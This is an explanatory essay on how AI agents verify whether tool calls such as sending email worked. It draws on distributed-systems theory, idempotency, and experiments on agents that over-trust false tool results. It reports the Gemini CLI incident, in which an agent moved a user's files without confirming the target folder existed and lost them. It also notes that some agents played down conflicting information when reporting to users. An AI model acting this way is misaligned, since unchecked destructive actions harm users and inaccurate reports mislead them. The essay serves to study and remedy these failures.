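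Even a trusted server's hint describes the tool in general. It can help the harness decide whether to ask the user before a call, but the agent can't learn from it whether this email was sent. A group working on the protocol is considering whether to allow such hints on results too.

### Why the agent needs some message back

In one strict sense of "know", an agent that has received nothing since its call can't know that the email went out, though it may have good reason to be confident that it did. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, studied systems of processes that communicate only by sending messages. In each event, a process sends a message, receives one, or does something internal, such as a calculation. A *computation* is a possible history of the whole system, in which no message arrives before it is sent.

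Two computations are *isomorphic* with respect to a process if that process goes through the same events in both. Writing x [P] y for this relation, they define knowledge as follows:

(P knows b) at x if and only if b is true at every y such that x [P] y.

In other words, a process knows something if it is true in every history that fits what has happened to that process.

Their theorem on gaining knowledge has a simple consequence for the email. Whether a mail server has accepted the message is a fact about the server, which only events at the server can change. If the fact becomes true and the agent later knows it, a chain of messages must have run from the server to the agent in between, perhaps through other programs. The reasoning goes like this:

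1. At first the server hasn't accepted the message, and later it does. Suppose that no chain of messages has run from the server to the agent in the meantime.
2. Take the actual history and delete everything the server did during that time. Also delete every event elsewhere that depended on it, such as another program's receipt of a message from the server.
3. What remains is still a possible history, because no remaining event needs a deleted one.
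4. All the agent's own events remain, since none of them depended on what the server did. The two histories are therefore isomorphic with respect to the agent.
5. In the shortened history the server hasn't accepted the message. So the agent doesn't know that it has.

Chandy and Misra also show that a process can't gain this kind of knowledge by sending a message or through an internal event. So an agent doesn't learn the server's state by sending the call or by reasoning about it for longer.

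This kind of knowledge requires more than a well-supported prediction, because a single possible history in which the server was down rules it out, even if that happens once in a million calls. A record of thousands of successes makes no difference to the theorem, but by Sarah Paul's standard it may be enough for the agent to know that it is sending the email. The theorem doesn't refute her, because she uses "know" in a less strict sense. Chandy and Misra say that most of their results don't carry over to systems with a notion of time, or to belief. If a system guaranteed that every email went out within a minute of the call, an agent with a clock could know after a minute that its email had gone, without receiving any message.

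An agent needs a reply to know that its tool call had the intended effect, but a reply may not be enough. If a faulty server could return "accepted" without accepting anything, then that reply doesn't give the agent knowledge in the strict sense. For real tools, it is therefore usually more useful to ask how probable the reply makes the effect.

The definition also limits what an agent can know about facts that can change. An agent can't know, in this sense, that its message is *still* in the server's queue, because the server could send it on at any moment without any change in the agent's own history. It can know that the server *has accepted* the message, because no later event undoes that. Similarly, after reading back a calendar entry, the agent has better grounds for saying that the entry showed 14 March when the tool read it than for saying that it shows 14 March now.

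### Acts that only find something out

A read-back is a different kind of act from the call it checks. Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, in *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, build this difference into a logic for planning. *Sensing* actions change only what an agent knows, while other actions change the world. Each kind has its own form of rule, as in their example of a robot that has to replace a halogen bulb:

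```text
changeBulb causes burnOut if switchOn
checkSwitch causes to know switchOn if not burnOut
```

If the lamp is on, changing the bulb will burn out the robot's circuits. The robot doesn't know whether the lamp is on, and flipping the switch might turn it on, so no plan made up only of actions that change the world is safe. The robot can plan safely by including a check of the switch. If the lamp is on, the robot turns it off and then changes the bulb. Otherwise, it changes the bulb at once.

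Lobo and colleagues also observe that actions with unpredictable effects, such as tossing a coin, remove knowledge. The mail call does this too. Before making it, the agent could say that its colleagues hadn't received this email, but afterwards it can't be sure either way until something comes back. A read-back can restore that knowledge and let the agent either finish or try again.

The logic assumes that whatever the agent knows is correct and that nobody else changes the world, so a check can't return a wrong answer. Those assumptions may not hold in an office. Even in the logic, a check can fail to answer the agent's question. In another example, a robot that looks learns whether the door is open only if it is facing the door. If it isn't, it at least finds out that it is facing the wrong way. A software agent that searches the wrong mailbox may instead get an empty list and conclude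 that the email never arrived.

A real check can also have effects, as when the agent sends ten colleagues a second email to ask whether they got the first.

### Timeouts and duplicate emails

Chandy and Misra prove that no process can detect another's failure without timeouts. A crashed server sends nothing, and a slow server hasn't sent anything yet, so the harness can't tell them apart by the missing reply alone. A timeout limits how long the harness waits, and someone has to set it by guessing how long replies normally take.

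Suppose that 1% of requests get lost on the way to the mail program and 1% of replies get lost on the way back, independently. Suppose also that the program sends the email whenever a request arrives, and that any reply that isn't lost arrives in time. There are two ways for a timeout to occur:

- The request gets lost, with probability 0.01.
- The request arrives but the reply gets lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

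The email went out only in the second case, so the probability that it went out, given a timeout, is

0.0099 / (0.01 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.497.

The mail program sends 99% of the agent's emails, but after a timeout the chance that this one went out is only about 50%. "The email failed" and "I sent the email" would therefore both be poor reports.

If the agent responds by making the same call again, nearly half of its retries will send a second copy. For 10,000 emails, the expected numbers are:

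| What the agent does after a timeout | Emails never sent | Emails sent twice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 100 | 0 |
| Retries once | 1 | 98 |
| Retries once with an idempotency key | 1 | 0 |

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a calendar entry to 14 March is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. An *idempotency key* is a unique label that makes a retry harmless. The harness attaches the same label to the first request and to any retry. The mail program records the labels it has handled, and if one arrives again, it returns the earlier result without sending another email.

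This works only if each intended email has its own label, which stays the same across retries. A harness that makes a new label for every call gets no protection. The mail program must also record the label and send the email as a single step, or a crash between the two can leave a sent email unrecorded.

The protocol leaves this to tool builders. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must make a new request with a new identifier, so the request's identifier can't serve as the key. A designer could instead make the key an ordinary argument of the tool. The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it.

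An agent can affect the outcome by giving up on a reply. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the rules for connections over the web, a server must treat a closed reply stream as a cancellation and should stop work "as soon as practical". A server asked to send an email may already have sent it before it stops.

The wording of a timeout error matters too, because the harness produces the message itself without hearing from the mail program. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification advises that local errors should not look like errors from the other side. "Send failed" would suggest to the model that the mail program had reported a failure, whereas "No reply after thirty seconds; the email may have been sent" gives the model a reason to look for the email before trying again.

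### How much a report of success adds

Suppose that sending an email works 98% of the time. The tool reports "success" after 99.9% of the emails that go through, but also after half of those that fail, perhaps because its code doesn't detect certain faults. Given a report of success, the probability that the email went through is

(0.98 × 0.999) / (0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 0.990.

The report raises the agent's confidence by only one percentage point, from 98% to 99%. Suppose the agent uses a read-back instead, which is just as good at confirming real successes but wrongly indicates success after only 1% of failures. The 0.5 in the formula becomes 0.01, and the agent's confidence becomes about 99.98%.

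The difference is easier to see in whole emails. Of 10,000 emails, 9,800 go through and 200 fail:

| | Tool's report | Read-back |
|---|---|---|
| "Success" after an email that went through | about 9,790 | about 9,790 |
| "Success" after an email that failed | 100 | 2 |
| Chance that the email went through, given "success" | 99.0% | 99.98% |
| Chance that it went through, given any other answer | 8.9% | 4.7% |

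The value of a success report depends mostly on how often the tool also reports success after a failure. If a tool reported success after every email, whatever happened, the agent's confidence would stay at 98%. A tool that reported success after every real success and half the failures would raise it only slightly.

An answer other than "success" from this tool is much more informative than "success". It lowers the probability that the email went through from 98% to about 9%. Roughly one in eleven of these emails still went through, so an agent that resends after every error will sometimes send a duplicate.

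The result also depends on the starting probability. If a new tool works only half the time, the same report raises the probability that it worked from 50% to about 67%, and the same read-back raises it to 99.0%. An agent with no information about a tool's reliability can't tell which of these figures applies, so it has more reason to do a read-back than an agent with a long record of successes with the tool.

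The agent could also use both the report and the read-back. If their errors are independent, two successes together raise the probability to about 99.99%. But suppose the mail program puts a copy of each email in its "Sent" folder before it contacts a server, and reports success once the copy is there. A read-back of that folder will find the email every time the tool has reported success, including the 100 times it was wrong, so the probability stays at 99.0% however often the agent checks.

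## Checking how agents read the results they get

Suppose the mail tool returns "Message queued." and the supplier's agent tells its user, "The team knows about the new date." The agent could have gone wrong in two ways. It may have ignored the result and assumed that its plan to tell the team had succeeded. Or it may have relied on the result but mistaken an acknowledgement for proof of delivery.

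An agent that makes the first mistake *carries its intention forward* and reports an action it only intended, much as some patients report movements they meant to make but did not. The second mistake is to *over-trust* a report by believing it even when it is wrong. Both mistakes can lead an agent to write the same sentence to the user, so the only way to distinguish them is to control what its tools return and watch what it does next.

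### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave language models a deliberately faulty calculator and tested them on planning for a simulated robot. The models often accepted wrong outputs that came without an error message, though a short warning in the prompt helped them catch more of these errors.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, recounts this work and takes the question to agents in the middle of longer jobs. Kraishan put a layer of software between the agent and its simulated tools, which covered such things as managing files, trading shares, booking travel and sending messages. In each trial the layer could introduce one fault at a chosen point, after which the tools worked normally. There were four faults:

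- The call returns a timeout error.
- The tool disappears, and the agent gets a message that it is unavailable.
- The tool rejects an argument, as if a programmer had renamed it.
- The call succeeds, but the result contains a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60%, or a list with an item missing.

Six models attempted 24 tasks twice under each fault and twice with no fault, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested a change to the prompt. In 226 of the 1,920 trials the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, and Kraishan left them out.

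| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| An ordinary result, with no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The three faults that came with an error message gave almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although they call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content a tool returns.

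The last row matters for reading the other two. If agents report a problem about 27% of the time when nothing is wrong, some of their reports after a wrong value probably had nothing to do with that value. Assuming that such reports occur at the same rate whether or not there is a fault, the share of wrong values that agents really caught is roughly

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44.

The same correction gives 0.88 for explicit errors, so the gap is wider than the raw figures suggest.

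However, an agent that misses a wrong value is not always trusting its tool too much. It can notice that a fuel level exceeds the size of the tank, or that a list has become shorter since it last looked. But a share price that is off by 20% may still be plausible, and an agent with no other source for the price has no reason to doubt it.

### How Kraishan decided that an agent had noticed

Another language model labelled each trial. It received one tool call, the result, and what the agent wrote next, but no information about whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the model's labels. On the 92 trials with both labels, the labels matched 85.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69.

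Kraishan first tried to separate agents that missed a problem from agents that noticed it and explained it away. Agreement on this distinction was much poorer, with a kappa of 0.47, so the published rates only show how often agents treated a result as a problem. This is unfortunate, because missing a problem and explaining it away are different mistakes.

The method also counts an agent as missing a fault if it noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it. That could affect the comparison between reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and instruct models, which answer more directly. Kraishan paired one of each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families and compared them on the same tasks and faults. Across 450 pairs, the reasoning models treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct models, but changed their next action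 10.4 points more often. Both recovered about equally often.

These results are not enough to conclude that reasoning makes agents less observant. The Qwen pair accounts for much of the difference, the Claude result depends on the analysis, and the DeepSeek difference is too small to rule out chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. All six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

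### When the action worked and only the report was false

In the wrong-value trials, the tool did what the agent had asked, and Kraishan's software changed only the text that came back. Suppose the mail server accepts the supplier's email for all ten colleagues, but the agent receives "Accepted for 7 recipients." If the agent overlooks the wrong number and writes "I've emailed the team", it is right, but if it believes the number, it may tell its user that three people didn't get the email, or send them a second copy.

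This helps explain why missed faults did little damage to the tasks. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the simulated environment ended up exactly as it did in a separate run by the same model without a fault. Models vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. After a wrong value, the rate was 60.4%, which is too close to that figure to show any harm. The rate clearly fell only when a tool disappeared, in which case it was 39.9%.

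Those figures measure what the agent did to the environment, not what it told the user. An agent that looks up a delivery date and gets the wrong one may leave every file and database in order but still misinform the user. Some of the agents that missed a wrong value also played down its conflict with earlier information when they reported back.

The wrong-value trials therefore test whether an agent believes a false report about an action that worked, not what happens when an action has no effect and the agent carries on as if it had worked.

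### The Gemini CLI incident

An incident in July 2025 appears to be a case of that kind. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes him calling himself a "curious product manager" rather than a developer. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its contents to another folder.

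WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's published account. The agent told Gupta that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there. Its command to create the folder failed, but it then issued the commands to move the files without first doing a read-back to confirm that the folder existed. Gupta couldn't find the new folder afterward. The agent couldn't find the files either, and told him that it had lost his data.

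Gupta's explanation of how the files disappeared is a reconstruction. According to him, the Windows "move" command gave every file the same new name because there was no folder to put them in, so each file overwrote the one before. A Hacker News thread about his post, reproduced on the site frontpage, quotes his warning that he knew almost nothing about how these commands work and that AI had helped him write the analysis. One commenter objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page also says only that the moves "allegedly" overwrote all but one file.

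The agent's own explanation was also a reconstruction. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the files were now in an unknown location. It inferred this from the missing folder, as anyone else with the log could have done.

We therefore can't tell which mistake the agent made. If the command returned an error and the agent went ahead anyway, it assumed that what it intended had happened. If the command returned text that looked like success, the agent trusted that text too much. If the command returned nothing, the mistake would be harder to classify, because many commands print nothing when they work. Listing the parent folder would have revealed the problem in all three cases, if the agent had taken the listing into account.

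### Does it help to tell an agent to check?

Kraishan tried the simplest remedy in the extra 480 trials by adding a line to the prompt that told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The instruction made no measurable difference. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, both within the range of chance. Detection of wrong values alone went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

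A longer instruction had more effect in ToolMaze, a test that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built from 270 simulated tools and describe in *When Tools Fail*. They wrote 400 tasks and ran each one without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault, for 2,000 cases in all. A fault could be explicit, such as a "service unavailable" error, or implicit, with a result in an acceptable format whose content made no sense. Either kind could go away if the agent tried again, or be permanent.

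Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted the tasks with an ordinary prompt, then attempted the faulty versions again with a prompt that warned them about tool failures. When a retry would have cleared an implicit fault, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 5.75% to 27.75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.75% to 43.25%.

Several differences might explain why this prompt worked and Kraishan's did not. Zhu and colleagues told the models what to look for, such as missing fields and unreasonable values. They also said that other combinations of tools might complete the task, and that the models should stop and report any step that no tools could complete. Many of the implicit faults they tested were blatant, including physically impossible values and answers to a different question. They also measured whether the models finished the task rather than whether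 they noticed the fault.

Even with the warning, agents recovered from implicit faults much less often than from explicit ones. Zhu and colleagues counted a recovery when an agent that met a fault retried successfully, found another way to do the task, or sensibly gave up on an impossible one. When a retry could fix the fault, models recovered from 81.4% of explicit faults and about 28% of implicit ones. When the fault was permanent, they recovered from 38.1% of explicit faults and about 18% of implicit ones. The average gap between explicit and implicit faults was 37 percentage points.

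Increasing model size alone may not close this gap. Among the six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 points in completing tasks without faults, but only 5 points in recovering from faults. This is weak evidence for a trend, though, because there are only six models, and they come from several developers and differ in much besides size.

Both prompts in ToolMaze also contained a rule against reporting a step as completed unless the agent had called the tool and received its result. This is a sensible way to keep an agent from treating an action it intended as one it has done. It doesn't prevent over-trust, because an agent can wait for a result, read it and wrongly believe it.

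### Letting other software check the result

A programmer can have other software check a tool's results instead of relying on the agent to spot bad ones. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns regularities from past runs in which the tools worked. For example, it might learn that a price is always positive, or that a certain field in the result always repeats an argument of the call. When a new result breaks one of these regularities, the monitor leaves the result unchanged and adds a note. The note describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use, but the agent can ignore it.

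A monitor for the mail tool could learn that the list of accepted addresses always matches the addresses in the call. It would then flag a result that listed only nine of the ten colleagues. But if the tool delivered nothing and returned the sentence "Delivered to all recipients", the monitor would have no list to compare with the call.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, all with implicit faults, using four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The models completed 35 of 320 attempts without the monitor (10.9%) and 90 of 320 with it (28.1%). A fifth model, from MiniMax, completed 5 of 80 without it and 20 of 80 with it. In a simulated shop with a different set of tools, one DeepSeek model's completion rate rose by 14 points and another's by 12.

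They then removed parts of the note to see which part helped. Without the list of other tools, agents did no better than with no note. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Describing the problem in more detail made no detectable difference, although the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

This complicates the explanation that agents fail because they believe false results. If belief were the whole problem, a warning alone should have helped. Perhaps the agents already had doubts in some cases but found no alternative, or accepted the warning but didn't know what to do. Kraishan also found that agents that treated a result as a problem recovered about as often (55.6% of the time) as agents that didn't (55.7%). Among trials with the same fault, there is a modest link between noticing and recovering, but it weakens after allowing for differences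 between models.

The monitor also misses some kinds of fault. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on faults modelled on published reports of failures in a working agent system, whose author had not seen the monitor's rules. It caught about 46% of them. It flagged 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured data, but only 6 of 27 where the error was inside plausible text. Using the monitor did not improve completion on these tasks. Wrong values still spread to later steps in about one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and around two thirds of those episodes passed the test anyway.

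### Histories that disagree with the world

In all these experiments the agent receives a false report and continues from it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, controlled the report and the real state separately. Their practical concern was that software that shortens an agent's context, repairs it after a mistake, or hands it to another agent might remove an error from the history without undoing its effects.

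In one experiment, an agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers saved 319 moments when an agent had already made a wrong entry. They gave GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 each saved situation with one of four versions of the history, always with the wrong entry still in the grid. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished squares ended up correct.

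| History that the new model received | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a true note giving the error and the correct entry | 65.8% |
| Rewritten, as if the agent had made the correct entry | 43.7% |

The correct entry appears in both the true note and the rewritten history, so a model that copied any correct answer it found would have done well with either. But the models did worse with the rewritten history than with no edit at all. More of the loss fell on other squares than on the rewritten one, and the researchers have no explanation for that. The loss on the rewritten square may have occurred because the models took it as finished and didn't go back to it. The note also differed from the rewritten history in that it came in a user's message and included a statement that work remained.

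The other experiment is closer to the supplier's email. The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, and stopped an agent just after it had changed something in a database. They then independently varied whether the history reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, in 1,040 runs based on 65 tasks.

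| Report in the history | Change in the database | Task completed, both models | GPT-5.5 repeated the request | Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Absent | 28.5% | 50.8% | 54.6% |
| Success | Present | 48.8% | 16.2% | 4.6% |
| Failure | Absent | 45.4% | 46.2% | 90.8% |
| Failure | Present | 38.5% | 16.2% | 53.1% |

A false report of success lowered completion by 17 points, and a true one raised it by 10. The researchers also tested six other models, and the overall pattern held at their stricter statistical standard in six of the eight models.

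False reports of failure also caused harm by leading the agent to create duplicate records. In 40 of the tasks, the original change added a new record to the database. When the record was there but the history showed a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical one in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history correctly showed success. In the supplier's case, this would mean a second email to all ten colleagues.

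The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, whereas the success message was whatever the application normally returned. Some of the duplicates may therefore have occurred because the failure message was more explicit.

### Which mistake do the results point to?

How often agents repeat a request is the best evidence so far on whether they carry their intentions forward. An agent that did so would rarely repeat a request in any of the four situations, because it would count the step as done whatever the report or the database showed. An agent that relied entirely on reports would repeat the request after a failure message but not after a success message. An agent that checked the database would repeat it whenever the change was missing.

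GPT-5.5 comes closest to the agent that checks. How often it repeated the request depended heavily on the state of the database and little on the report. It still left a missing change unfixed about half the time, and its completion rate depended heavily on the report, so it was not simply ignoring the report. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to both the report and the database. Neither model behaved like an agent that merely assumes its plans have worked.

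Kraishan's figures on explicit errors support the same conclusion, since agents ignored a plain error message in fewer than one trial in ten. When agents get a result back, trusting it too much seems to be the more common mistake, at least in these simulated tasks.

None of these experiments withheld the result altogether, and even Kraishan's timeouts gave the agent an explicit error. This is an important gap, because an agent would be most likely to carry an intention forward when no report comes back to correct it. Claude Sonnet 5 was also continuing work that GPT-5.5 had started, so any intention it had about the earlier step came from reading the history.

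An experiment with the mail tool could fill the gap. In a test environment, researchers would control whether the email goes out and what result the tool returns to the agent, and then ask the agent, "Has the team been emailed?"

| Did the email go out? | What comes back | Agent that carries its intention forward | Agent that over-trusts reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | An explicit failure | "Yes" | "No" |
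| No | Nothing | "Yes" | Says it can't tell, or checks |
| No | A false report of success | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Yes | A false report of failure | "Yes" | "No", and may resend |

The other three rows can separate the two mistakes, but a false report of success can't, because both kinds of agent give the same wrong answer to it. As in the test with substituted calls, researchers would also need an outside reader and a way to alter the states before the call. If the outside reader says "Yes" just as often when no result has come back, the agent's answer may reflect only an assumption that mail tools usually work.

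### Two mistakes, two remedies

If an agent assumes its actions did what it intended, better reports from its tools won't help much, because it isn't using them. The harness has to make the agent use the results. It could refuse to run a step that depends on an earlier one until a check has passed, for example by blocking file moves into a new folder until a listing shows that the folder exists. It could also require the agent to quote the part of a result that supports each claim it makes to the user.

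The requirement to quote would be useless against over-trust, because an agent that has received a false "Delivered to all recipients" can quote it word for word. The remedy has to be better evidence, from tools that report only what they have confirmed, monitors that catch impossible values, and read-backs that don't depend on the same faulty source. The experiments with the monitor's notes suggest that the agent also needs something it can do when a check fails.

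A read-back that the harness enforces can guard against both mistakes, but it requires an extra call each time. That call is well worth making when a folder is about to receive someone's only copy of their files. Before requiring a read-back for every address on every routine email, a company might reasonably prefer to find out which mistake its agent tends to make.
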